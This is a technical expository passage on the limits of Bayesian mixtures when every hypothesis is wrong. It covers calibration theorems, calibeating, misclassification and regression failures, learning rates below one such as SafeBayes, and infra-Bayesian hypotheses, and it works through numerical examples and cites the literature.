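*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a similar pair of coins, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and points out that the problem disappears if the learner also considers every bias in between. Laplace's rule, which covers all biases, loses 203 bits on the 200 digits of π, compared with the mixture's 233. Adding only the fair coin, with a weight of 1/3 for each hypothesis, would also work and would limit the regret against any of the three to 1.58 bits.

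The enlarged mixture strictly dominates the original, so the argument from dominance supports the repair. As with the smoothed language model for *Alice*, though, someone first has to notice what is missing, which is easy for a single coin but much harder for a model of the weather.

Huggins and Miller propose a repair that requires no new hypothesis. The learner draws many artificial data sets at random from its observations, calculates the hypotheses' weights from each one, and averages those weights. If these data sets are suitably smaller than the original, the averaged weights of two equally good hypotheses converge to 1/2 each. In the coin example, this would bring the forecast to the correct 0.5. The method takes about a hundred times as much calculation, and it is slightly too cautious when one of the hypotheses is true. The averaged weights also do not follow Bayes' rule, so the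 one-bit bound does not apply to them. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) similarly finds that a learner who under-reacts to data may do better than a Bayesian in Berk's setting.

### What bounded loss leaves open

Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI use the regret bound to answer the objection that Bayesian learning makes sense only if the truth is among the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are treated as experts and the weights as measures of how much the learner trusts them, the bound holds whatever the world is like. On this view, a learner with the universal prior assumes only that the predictors it competes with are computable, even if the world is not.

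The reply is correct, and the two coins illustrate it, since the learner predicts nearly as well as either hypothesis although neither is true. But a learner with a small predictive loss may still have other problems. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its weights may oscillate and that it may lose calibration, estimate means badly, misjudge latent variables (quantities it never observes directly) and get causes wrong. The coins show the first two problems.

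A learner's forecasts can become accurate even when its weights keep oscillating. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes a learner whose hypotheses are Markov chains with every finite memory length, none of which is the true source. Longer chains approximate the source better and better, so the weight keeps moving from one chain to the next. The forecasts still converge to the true probabilities, but the learner is always wrong about something as basic as whether the source can ever produce 010.

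A bad estimate of a mean is easy to construct. Suppose a lottery never pays anything, and the learner's best hypothesis assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a billion-dollar payout on each draw. That hypothesis loses only 1.4 bits per million draws, so the learner comes to rely on it and expects to win an average of $1,000 per draw. Raising the hypothesized payout can make the estimate arbitrarily bad without changing the log loss.

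The identity of the coin is a latent variable, and the learner is nearly always confident and wrong about it. Better forecasts need not correct this. Autzen, in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (2018), considers someone who tosses a fair coin but believes it must be biased towards heads or towards tails, and argues that Bayesian methods then tend to confirm a false model as the data grow. Suppose each of these two views gives equal weight to all biases on its side of 1/2. The forecasts then follow Laplace's rule and approach 1/2. But the probability that the coin favours heads is about 92 per cent after 50 digits of π and 20 per cent after 200, and it never converges.

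A learner can predict observations with the right probabilities and still be wrong about what causes them. Suppose a switch is on half the time and controls a lamp, which matches it in 90 per cent of observations. One hypothesis is that the switch controls the lamp and they match 80 per cent of the time. The other is that the lamp controls the switch and they match 90 per cent of the time. The second hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, so it gains an average of 0.053 bits per observation on the first, or about 53 bits after a thousand observations. The learner is then calibrated but practically certain that the lamp controls the switch, so it wrongly expects unscrewing the lamp to turn off the switch.

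Demski and Garrabrant mention that a Bayesian learner's beliefs about mathematics also oscillate if it simply updates on each newly proved theorem, which is part of the motivation for logical induction.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

The two-coin learner would not have predicted its own failure. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, and we select days by any rule that uses only information available beforehand, such as "days after a rainy day" or "days with a forecast of about 30 per cent". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster's prior gives probability 1 that the difference between the average forecast on those days and the proportion of them on which it rains tends to zero.

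The proof requires only that, under the prior, each forecast error averages zero given everything that came before. Consider the sum of the errors on the selected days, with the first divided by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on. Its variance never exceeds ¼·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41, so the sum converges with probability 1. By Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the errors then tends to zero.

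The theorem covers every prior, including mixtures whose weights change, but its "probability 1" is calculated from the learner's own prior. The two-coin learner is certain that the coin is one of its two biased coins. If it were, one side would pull steadily ahead and the forecasts of 75 per cent would come true 75 per cent of the time. The learner gives zero probability to the endless swings in the lead that a fair coin produces.

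Dominance extends the theorem to more sources of data. If P dominates Q, any event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. By the theorem, miscalibration has probability 0 under P, so a learner with prior P is calibrated, with probability 1, on data from any process that P dominates. The normalised universal prior is therefore calibrated in the long run on data from every computable source. This is a benefit of a widely dominant prior, but only if Q generates the data. If Q is only a competing predictor, the regret bound still holds, but the learner may be miscalibrated.

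Dawid found the theorem troubling. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a reasonable person would not rule out being one of them, yet the rules of probability force a Bayesian to rule it out. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own priors as they would any statistical system, and modify or replace those that fail, even though this breaks the rules of probability. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, replied that a Bayesian's belief in their own calibration is not unreasonable, because it concerns only the infinitely distant future and no finite record can contradict it.

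Kadane is right about the limit, but a finite record can still be strong evidence against a prior. After 200 digits of π, a fair-coin forecast has scored 33 bits better than the two-coin mixture, and the mixture assigned a lead that large a probability of at most about 2⁻³³, or one in eight billion.

### Calibration on every sequence

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some prior could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can be. Suppose that whenever the forecast is x, it rains with some other probability f(x). For instance, it might rain on about 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent. Since f(x) always differs from x, the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value it uses infinitely often.

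The argument applies to any forecaster that uses a fixed rule to forecast from past outcomes, including every Bayesian mixture. A cruder version, much like the sequences in Putnam's argument, produces heads whenever the forecast for heads is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. Against the two-coin mixture, this gives tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. Heads never come up when the learner gives them a 50 per cent chance and always come up when it gives them 37.5 per cent.

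Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, solved this problem by letting the forecaster choose its forecasts partly at random. Each outcome may depend on the forecaster's method, but not on that round's random draw. Under this condition, a forecaster can be calibrated, to any desired accuracy, on every sequence.

A later proof by Sergiu Hart explains why. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the probability that nature will choose rain. It can then announce that probability, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Over T rounds, the rounding adds an error of order T/N. Chance adds an error of order √(T/N) at each of the N values, or √(TN) in total. These errors are equal when N is the cube root of T, which gives a total error of order T^(2/3). Game theory's minimax theorem then implies that some randomised method does as well without knowing nature's probabilities.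 For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the two-coin mixture's error on a fair coin would be around 250,000.

The exponent of 2/3 stood for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it in 2025 by an unspecified amount. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, turned their result into an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Ignoring constants, this lowers the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500. The best known lower bound has an exponent of 0.54389, which gives an error of about 1,800 over a million rounds, so much larger reductions may be possible.

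Part of the difficulty is that the definition treats forecasts of 50 per cent and 50.0001 per cent as unrelated. Smooth calibration pools forecasts that are close together, and a forecaster can achieve it without randomness. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe a deterministic method from 2025 whose forecasts over T rounds can always be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1. Over a million rounds, that is an average of at most about 0.2 percentage points per forecast.

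Ji and Gu proved, with some help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, that no forecasting method can guarantee calibration error of lower order than √T. Their adversary makes heads more likely whenever heads have so far exceeded the forecasts. A fair coin alone would not force this much error, because the forecaster could cancel its past errors by adjusting its forecasts slightly. Against this adversary, the forecaster can reduce the excess of heads only by forecasting above the true probability, so heads come up too rarely when its forecasts are high. If it instead lets the excess reach √T/3, the adversary produces heads in every remaining round, and the excess can never shrink.

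Bayesian mixtures do not generally have even this weaker property. Laplace's rule has it on any sequence in which the proportion of heads converges, including one that alternates between heads and tails forever. But the rule fails Dawid's stricter tests on the alternating sequence, because it still forecasts about a 50 per cent chance of heads after each head, even though the next result is always tails.

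### Averages of calibrated forecasts

A mixture's forecast is an average of its experts' forecasts, and that average can be miscalibrated even when every expert is calibrated. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging distinct calibrated forecasts with fixed positive weights never produces a calibrated forecast.

For example, suppose that air pressure and humidity each point to rain on half of all days, independently. It always rains when both do, never when neither does, and half the time when only one does. A forecaster who sees only the pressure gives a 75 per cent chance of rain when it points to rain and 25 per cent when it doesn't, and is calibrated. The same is true of a forecaster who sees only the humidity. But the average of their forecasts is not calibrated, because it always rains when the average is 75 per cent and never rains when it is 25 per cent.

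The general proof is short. Let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if not, let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts, and let p = w·p₁ + (1−w)·p₂. For a calibrated forecast, the average of Y times the forecast equals the average of the forecast squared. If p were calibrated as well, it would follow that

E[p²] = w·E[p₁²] + (1−w)·E[p₂²].

But expanding the square shows that the left side is smaller than the right by w(1−w)·E[(p₁−p₂)²], which is zero only if the two forecasts always agree.

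The theorem assumes fixed weights, so it does not apply directly to a Bayesian mixture, whose weights depend on the experts' records. In the weather example, the two forecasters differ only on days when it rains half the time, so the log odds between them again follow a random walk. After enough days, the mixture almost matches one forecaster, and while it does, it is nearly calibrated. The oscillation that ruined the coin forecasts is harmless here because both forecasters are calibrated. But the mixture never learns to combine their information, and it still gives rain a 75 per cent chance on days when rain is certain.

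Weights can also vary with the question rather than with past success, as in the neural networks called mixtures of experts. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network can lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes, even if each expert stays reliable on its own share. Suppose two kinds of question both get an averaged forecast of 60 per cent, but the true frequency is 70 per cent for the first kind and 50 per cent for the second. The forecast is calibrated when both kinds are equally common. If the first becomes three times as common as the second, the overall frequency rises to 65 per cent. Sending each question to a single expert avoids the problem under a broad class of such changes.

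### Bounded regret and calibration together

Miscalibration matters most to someone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose a ticket costs 65 cents and pays $1 if the next toss is heads. In the first hundred digits of π, the two-coin learner buys 69 tickets for $44.85 and wins $32, a loss of $12.85. Someone who believed in the tails coin would buy no tickets and lose nothing, even though the learner's log loss on the same tosses is within one bit of the tails coin's. Over a million tosses of a fair coin, the learner would lose about $75,000 on average. Hutter's bound on decision losses does not apply here, because it assumes that the data come from one of the hypotheses.

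Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts are calibrated if and only if a decision maker who always takes the best action according to them has vanishing average regret in every decision problem with bounded stakes. Regret here is measured against the best fixed response to each forecast, such as "never buy when the forecast is 75 per cent". Calibration therefore gives decision makers a guarantee that a log-loss bound does not. However, it does not show skill, since someone who always says 50 per cent about an alternating sequence is also calibrated.

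A forecaster's total loss is the sum of its calibration error and a second term, called refinement, which is the loss that would remain if someone replaced each forecast with the frequency that actually followed it. For the two coins, refinement on a fair coin is about 1 bit a toss, which is the least anyone can achieve. Nearly all of the extra 0.2 bits is calibration error, and the learner can remove it by treating its own forecasts as data:

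1. Sort the tosses into three groups, according to whether the mixture's forecast is at least 70 per cent, at most 30 per cent, or in between.
2. Within each group, forecast with Laplace's rule, counting only the earlier tosses in that group.

On the first hundred digits of π, this procedure loses 105.5 bits and the mixture loses 120. Foster and Hart call the general idea "calibeating", because the method beats a forecaster by the amount of that forecaster's calibration error. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that under log loss the extra loss is of order log T for each distinct forecast value, and that no method can do substantially better. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm that has low regret for log loss, squared loss and many other measures at once.

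If the heads coin is the true one, the correction is unnecessary. The corrected forecaster loses about 10 bits over a million tosses while learning this, and the loss keeps growing slowly, so it has no constant regret bound against the original hypotheses. An equal mixture of the original prior and the corrected forecaster restores this bound. The mixture stays within two bits of each coin and within one bit of the corrected forecaster, and it strictly dominates the original prior. Dawid held that recalibrating one's own forecasts is incoherent, since it gives one event two different probabilities. This objection doesn't apply to the mixture, because the correction is among its hypotheses from the start.

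Dominance probably can't do more for calibration than this. The new mixture is still deterministic, so by Oakes's argument it is miscalibrated on some sequences. To be calibrated on every sequence, the learner has to randomise. Chen and colleagues give a method that does this while following any reference forecaster, which could be a Bayesian mixture. It rounds forecasts to a grid and combines two advisers. One repeats the reference forecast, and the other corrects the learner's forecasts using the outcomes that followed them in the past. The rule that weights the advisers favours the reference forecaster, so the learner can fall behind it by only a constant amount but can fall behind the corrector by an amount of order √(T·log T).

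With two possible outcomes and a grid spacing of 1/√T, their theorem bounds the expected regret against the reference by a constant. The calibration error, measured as the total squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this is a typical gap of about 3 percentage points, ignoring constants. So a learner can have both bounded regret and calibration if its forecasts can be random and its average calibration error can shrink slowly.

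However, the guarantee is for squared error, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for log loss. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of possible outcomes grows. With three outcomes, the same spacing makes the calibration bound as large as the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. A coarser grid can bring both regret and calibration error to about √T, but then the constant bound no longer holds. With the 84 symbols of *Alice*, the best exponent for calibration is 83/85. Again ignoring constants, this allows an error of about three-quarters of the maximum over the length of the book.

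## Classification and regression with a slightly wrong model

People who use a learner's forecasts often care about something other than log loss. The owner of a spam filter counts mislabelled messages, and an engineer who predicts temperatures may look at the squared error. Hutter's bound on decision losses shows that a small regret in log loss keeps such losses small too if the data come from one of the learner's hypotheses. But if the model is even slightly wrong, a mixture can have a lower log loss than all its hypotheses and still make more errors than the best of them, however much data it gets.

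### A good classifier that never gains weight

A classifier gives each input a label, 0 or 1. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so a standard method pairs each classifier with an error rate θ and assumes that the label differs from the classifier's answer with probability θ, whatever the input. The learner mixes over all classifiers and error rates and chooses the more probable label. In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove that this learner's error rate can stay above that of the best classifier forever. When the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, the learner's error rate can remain as high as about 25.9 per cent.

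An earlier version of the paper (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) describes a variant of the construction in which the model's only mistake is to assume the same error rate for all inputs. The variant has one good classifier and an endless list of bad ones. With suitable numbers, it works as follows.

- Half of the inputs are easy, and every classifier labels them correctly.
- On the hard inputs, the good classifier is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Each bad classifier is wrong half the time, independently of the others.

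The good classifier therefore has an error rate of 20 per cent, and each bad one has an error rate of 25 per cent. Suppose 500 of the first 1,000 inputs are hard. A given bad classifier labels all 500 correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so roughly the first 2⁵⁰⁰ bad classifiers probably include one that does. The theorem covers weights that fall slowly along the list, and under one such choice this lucky classifier starts with a weight of about 2⁻⁵¹⁸. Learning that its error rate is near zero takes about another 10 bits. The good classifier, with its 200 errors, loses about 727 bits. After the 1,000 inputs, the lucky classifier is ahead by almost 200 bits, even if the good one started with 99 per cent of the weight.

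The lucky classifier soon makes mistakes, because it was only guessing on the hard inputs. But by then, other classifiers further down the list have perfect records on all the data so far, and the weight moves to them. At any time, most of the weight is on a huge number of bad classifiers that have been lucky so far. They agree on every easy input and split about evenly on the hard ones, so the mixture is almost certain of the easy labels and gives each hard label a probability of about 1/2. The table compares forecasters on 1,000 new inputs after learning for a long time.

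| Forecaster | Log loss (bits) | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Good classifier, with θ = 0.2 | 722 | 200 |
| A single bad classifier, with θ = 0.25 | 811 | 250 |
| The learner's mixture | about 500 | about 250 |
| The true probabilities | 486 | 200 |

The mixture's log loss is close to the lowest possible because its predictions distinguish easy inputs from hard ones. No single hypothesis can do this, since each has the same error rate everywhere. On the hard inputs, the mixture fails to capture the good classifier's small advantage. Capturing it would reduce the log loss by only 0.03 bits per hard input, but it would prevent a fifth of the errors.

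Bayes' rule keeps the weight on the bad classifiers because a group's total weight changes according to the probability that the group's mixture gives to the data. The bad classifiers together lose about 0.5 bits per input and the good one loses 0.72, so the group gains weight relative to the good classifier even though each of its members predicts worse on new inputs.

The log-loss guarantee puts some limit on the errors, because each wrong label adds at least one bit to the mixture's log loss. Grünwald and Langford use this to show that if the best classifier has error rate μ, the learner's long-run average error rate is at most H(μ) = −μ·log₂ μ − (1−μ)·log₂(1−μ). For a best error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is about 8 per cent. For 20 per cent, it is about 72 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

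The same weights can produce much better results with a different rule. Grünwald and Langford's alternative picks the classifier with the smallest value of

observed error rate + √((ln(1/w) + ln m) / (2m)),

where w is the classifier's starting weight and m is the number of examples. After the 1,000 examples above, the lucky classifier scores 0 + 0.43 and the good one 0.20 + 0.06, so the rule picks the good one. Its error rate converges to the best available for any positive weights and any source of independent examples. The Bayesian learner can fail even when its weights are exactly right, in the sense that nature picks the best classifier at random with those probabilities.

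The failure depends on how quickly the weights fall along the list. If they fell like 1/k² for the kth classifier, a lucky classifier would take twice as many bits to specify, and the good classifier would win in this example. The failure would still occur in some problems with a lower best error rate, such as 5 per cent. The theorem requires log₂(1/w) to exceed log₂ k by no more than a lower-order term. The weights 2^(−K(k)), which have the best provable regret bounds up to a constant, meet this condition. Making the weights fall as slowly as possible keeps the learner from neglecting hypotheses far down the list, but here it also gives the lucky classifiers enough weight to win.

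Like van Erven and colleagues, Grünwald and Langford consider wrong models hard to avoid in practice, because people rarely know how the noise depends on the input. They concede that their method of turning classifiers into probabilities is more common for classifiers with numerical outputs than for those that output only 0 or 1. Bayesians who use decision trees, for example, usually give each leaf its own error rate, which avoids the false assumption but needs a much larger model.

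### Curve fitting with uneven noise

The classification example needs an infinite list of unusual classifiers, but a similar failure occurs in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulate a learner that predicts a number Y from up to 50 or 100 input variables. The learner's pth model uses the first p variables and assumes that Y is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise, with the same variance for all inputs. The learner mixes over all the models, giving more weight to those with fewer variables.

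In the control experiment, the learner's assumptions are true. Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the other experiment, a coin toss decides whether each data point is easy or ordinary. At an easy point, all the variables and Y are zero. Ordinary points follow the same formula as in the control, but with noise variance 1/20, so the average variance is still 1/40. There are no outliers, and the easy points lie exactly on the correct line. The learner's model contains that line and gives the right average variance, so its only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same at every point.

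Averaged over 30 runs, the learner does very well in the control experiment, and increasing the number of variables from 50 to 100 makes almost no difference. With the easy points, it puts most of its weight on models with far too many variables. With 50 variables, its squared error is about three times the optimum until it has seen about 100 points. It also predicts much smaller errors than it makes. It recovers eventually, but much later with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that with infinitely many variables it would probably never recover, though they have not proved this.

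The log-loss guarantee holds throughout. Because each hypothesis has continuous parameters, the bound grows with the number of points n. It is about 3·log₂ n bits plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant at n = 100. In a typical run, the mixture is well ahead of the best single hypothesis at that stage. Its lead at about 90 points is so large that the learner's own prior assigned it a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression", since a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

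For a single hypothesis with variance σ², log loss and squared error go together. Its expected log loss, in natural logarithms, is

(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½·ln(2πσ²),

so for a fixed variance, the hypothesis with the lowest log loss also has the lowest squared error. But this formula doesn't apply to a mixture of normal distributions with different means, which need not be normal or have the same variance everywhere.

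A simplified example shows how a mixture of poor hypotheses can beat the best single hypothesis. Suppose the true curve is zero everywhere. Half of the data points lie exactly on it at x = 0, and the rest are spread over other values of x with noise variance 1. The best single hypothesis is a flat line with noise variance 1/2. The mixture consists of many wiggly curves, each with noise variance 0.1, that all pass through zero at x = 0. At any other x, their heights are spread around 0.5 with variance 0.9.

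Each wiggly curve loses, on average, almost 6 bits per point more than the flat line. But the mixture of all of them has variance 0.1 at x = 0 and, because the curves disagree, variance 1 elsewhere. This pattern resembles the uneven noise, so the mixture loses 0.6 bits per point less than the flat line, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the curves as a group. The mixture's average curve is still wrong by 0.5 at every x other than zero, so its squared error is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the flat line.

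In the experiments, the learner eventually recovers because, once there are many more points than variables, it can no longer keep finding complicated curves that fit the data so far. The problem persists in a milder form when the easy points have a little noise. Other standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe trouble with these data.

### A learning rate below 1

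Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner respond less strongly to data. They add a learning rate η between 0 and 1 and replace the usual weight of hypothesis i after data x by a weight proportional to

w(i)·Qᵢ(x)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. Several researchers had proposed the idea earlier for other purposes.

In the classification example, lowering the rate to 1/4 is enough for the good classifier to gain about 14 bits per thousand inputs on the bad ones as a group, whereas at the normal rate they gain about 220 on it. The lower rate shrinks the reward for a perfect record but leaves a lucky classifier's small starting weight unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen give a more general explanation. If the rate η is below a critical value, the modified rule gives the same weights as ordinary Bayesian updating on an altered set of hypotheses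 that does contain the truth, so the usual convergence results apply.

The learner still has a constant regret bound at any fixed rate. In each round, it forecasts with the average of the hypotheses' probabilities under its current weights. Since η is at most 1, this average is at least as large as another kind of average, in which one raises each probability to the power η, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/η. These second averages multiply over the rounds to

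(Σᵢ w(i)·Qᵢ(x)^η)^(1/η) ≥ w(i)^(1/η)·Qᵢ(x).

The learner's forecasts therefore define a prior that dominates every hypothesis with the constant w(i)^(1/η), and the regret bound rises from log₂(1/w(i)) to (1/η)·log₂(1/w(i)). For a weight of one in a thousand and a rate of 0.4, the bound rises from 10 bits to 25. Choosing the rate by regret bound alone would always give η = 1, which had a much larger squared error in these experiments.

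The best rate depends on the unknown source, so the learner has to estimate it. Choosing the rate with the lowest total log loss doesn't work, because hypercompression lowers that total. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm instead measures the log loss the learner would expect if it forecast with a single hypothesis, drawn at random according to its current weights. Poor hypotheses score badly on this measure even if their mixture predicts well. The algorithm tries a range of rates and keeps the one with the lowest total on this measure.

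In the experiments, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. With the easy points included, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as in the control experiment to reach the same error, which is reasonable because half of the points carry almost no information. The published version also cites a study by De Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayesian learning on several real data sets.

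A low rate can slow learning, since the learner may need about 1/η times as much data to converge. Someone who cares only about log loss has no reason to use a low rate here, because the ordinary mixture has lower log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen add in the supplementary material to the published paper that neither a lower rate nor SafeBayes can handle every problem a wrong model causes.

### Choices that affect the data

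A wrong model can do more lasting damage when the learner's choices determine what it observes. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study a learner that uses Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its weights and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. They work out every possible long-run outcome for two actions, two hypotheses and normally distributed rewards.

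For example, suppose a firm chooses between a high and a low price and has two hypotheses about its average daily profit. Under hypothesis A, the high price earns 10 and the low price earns 6. Under hypothesis B, the high price earns 5 and the low price earns 9. Neither hypothesis is true. The table shows two possibilities for the true average profits.

| True profit at the high price | True profit at the low price | Closer hypothesis at the high price | Closer hypothesis at the low price | Long-run result |
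|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5 | A | B | The firm settles on one price, possibly the worse one |
| 7 | 6.5 | B | A | The firm switches between the prices forever |

In the first case, the best price under each hypothesis produces data that favor that hypothesis, so the firm becomes sure of one of them, and which one depends on chance. In the second case, whenever the firm starts to trust one hypothesis, it charges a price that produces evidence for the other. If the firm settles on the worse price in the first case, it loses 0.5 a day compared with the better one. In the second, it loses 0.5 on a fixed share of days. Either way, its total loss grows in proportion to time.

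If the firm starts with equal weights, its mixture's log loss on the profits it observes is never more than one bit above that of either hypothesis. But this bound covers only the prices the firm charged, and both hypotheses in the comparison are wrong. Dai and colleagues also find a third case, where one hypothesis is closer to the truth at both prices and the firm comes to trust it. Even then, the firm does well only if the better price is optimal under that hypothesis. They expect that a learner with many hypotheses will usually settle on one or a few rather than switch among them all.

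### When no mixture keeps up with its experts

In all these examples, the mixture's log loss stays close to or below that of its best hypothesis. Even this can fail if the class is large enough. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proves one theorem for learners whose class contains the truth and another for learners who treat the class as a set of competitors.

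The theorem for the realizable case holds for any class of probability distributions over sequences, however large and unstructured. For any predictor at all, there is a mixture of countably many members of the class that does almost as well on data from every member. After n rounds, its expected log loss is greater than the predictor's by at most

8·log₂ n + a term of order log log n.

For a million rounds, the main term is about 159 bits. So if the truth is in the class, the learner gives up very little by using a Bayesian mixture, provided it finds the right weights.

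To construct the mixture, Ryabko looks, for each length n, for a small set of members that together cover nearly all the sequences that matter. A sequence matters if some member gives it more probability than the predictor does, or not much less. Each step adds the member that covers the most remaining probability. The weight is then divided among the sets for all lengths, which contributes to the logarithmic term.

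A constant cannot replace the logarithmic term in general. Suppose the class consists of all binary sequences that end in an unbroken run of 0s, each predicted with certainty. A fair-coin forecast loses one bit a round on all of them, while a mixture that gives every sequence some weight has a finite total loss on each. The sequences whose last 1 comes at round n or later have a total weight that tends to zero as n grows, but their first n symbols can take at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ forms, so the mixture must give some of these beginnings much less probability than the coin does. As n grows, its regret against the coin on such beginnings exceeds any fixed limit, so no mixture of these sequences dominates the fair coin.

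In the competitive setting, Ryabko constructs a class of experts for which every Bayesian mixture's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, although another predictor's average regret tends to zero. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2. There is one expert for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the proportion of 1s approaches a fixed value, such as 11 per cent, at a suitable rate. While the data match the expert's sequence, it gives 1 a probability of 11 per cent and 0 the remaining 89 per cent. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 with certainty forever.

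On its own sequence, each expert loses about half a bit a round. A biased coin that gives 1 a probability of 11 per cent does just as well on all of these sequences, and mixing it with a few simple forecasts for runs of 2s gives a predictor that does about as well as every expert on any data. But the Bayesian learner has to mix the experts themselves. After each symbol, some of them have just had their first mismatch and now predict 2, so the mixture gives some probability to a symbol that never comes. On average, this adds another half a bit a round, so after 1,000 rounds the mixture has lost about 1,000 bits and the best expert about 500. Different weights would reduce the loss on some sequences and increase it on others, but the mixture's average loss over these sequences can't fall below this rate.

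This doesn't contradict the constant regret bound, which requires each hypothesis to have a positive weight. The class contains uncountably many experts, but only countably many of them can have positive weights if the weights sum to 1. As Ryabko points out, the problem can't arise in a countable class, such as the hypotheses of the universal prior.

An uncountable class doesn't always cause trouble, though. Laplace's rule works for a continuum of coin biases because coins with similar biases give similar forecasts. Ryabko's experts make opposite forecasts as soon as one of their sequences departs from the data, so the learner can't substitute one expert for another. A finite version has the same practical problem. Covering the typical sequences of the first 1,000 symbols takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ experts, and with equal weights the regret bound is about 500 bits, or half a bit per round.

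### Enlarging the model

Ryabko advises enlarging the class until it contains the process that generates the data, even if no predictor can then bring the average loss to zero. For example, if a coin's bias sometimes changes without warning, the class should include every possible pattern of changes. The learner will never predict the changes, but the theorem ensures that some mixture does as well as possible in the worst case.

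This works well when the false assumption is known. In the regression experiments, the learner needs hypotheses in which the noise depends on the inputs. In the classification example, it needs separate error rates for easy and hard inputs. Enlarging the set of hypotheses in a general-purpose way helps less. Adding every possible mixture of the existing hypotheses would restore convergence to the lowest log loss, but Grünwald and Langford warn that the distribution with the lowest log loss may classify worse than the best original classifier. For regression, it would also mean allowing the noise to be any combination of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Ryabko's theorem does not give the right weights either, and its measure of success is log loss.

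Some processes may be too complex to include among a learner's hypotheses. The forum essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that a learner can't run a hypothesis that needs more computation than the learner has. If the learner is part of the world it is trying to predict, an exact model of that world would have to contain the learner and everything else.

A commenter on the essay doubts that this always prevents learning. Suppose a learner must find out whether a function returns the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to calculate in general. But the learner can ask about a network of ten points that are all connected, where the answers are 10 and 1, so one question is enough to identify the function. The reply is that such cases are rare, and that nobody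 can write down a class of hypotheses that is possible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. The commenter has shown that a hypothesis can be easy to identify without being easy to compute, but a learner that has to forecast the function's next value would still need to compute it.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

The essay recommends infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning theory. A hypothesis in this framework is a set of probability distributions, so the learner can specify the parts of the world it understands and leave the rest open. It judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set.

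The essay's example is a betting game with two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50 per cent chance of "yes". An opponent called Omega picks one of them, and the player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the player's bets. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of bet has no effect on whether it is correct, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round and always bets. But if the answers are independent, Bob's bets would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick a question that he gets wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10).

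Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of distributions that covers every way Omega might pick the question. Whatever bets she makes, she has an expected loss under at least one of these distributions. Refusing to bet gives her zero under all of them, so she refuses. She doesn't need a model of how Omega thinks, which could be too complex for her to compute.

The same idea suggests a different hypothesis for the classification example: that a classifier mislabels 20 per cent of inputs in some unknown pattern. This hypothesis is a set of distributions that includes the true one, in which some inputs are easy and others are hard. Someone who uses that classifier expects to be wrong 20 per cent of the time, whatever the pattern. Grünwald and Langford's alternative rule succeeds for much the same reason. It estimates how often each classifier errs without assuming anything about which inputs it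 gets wrong.

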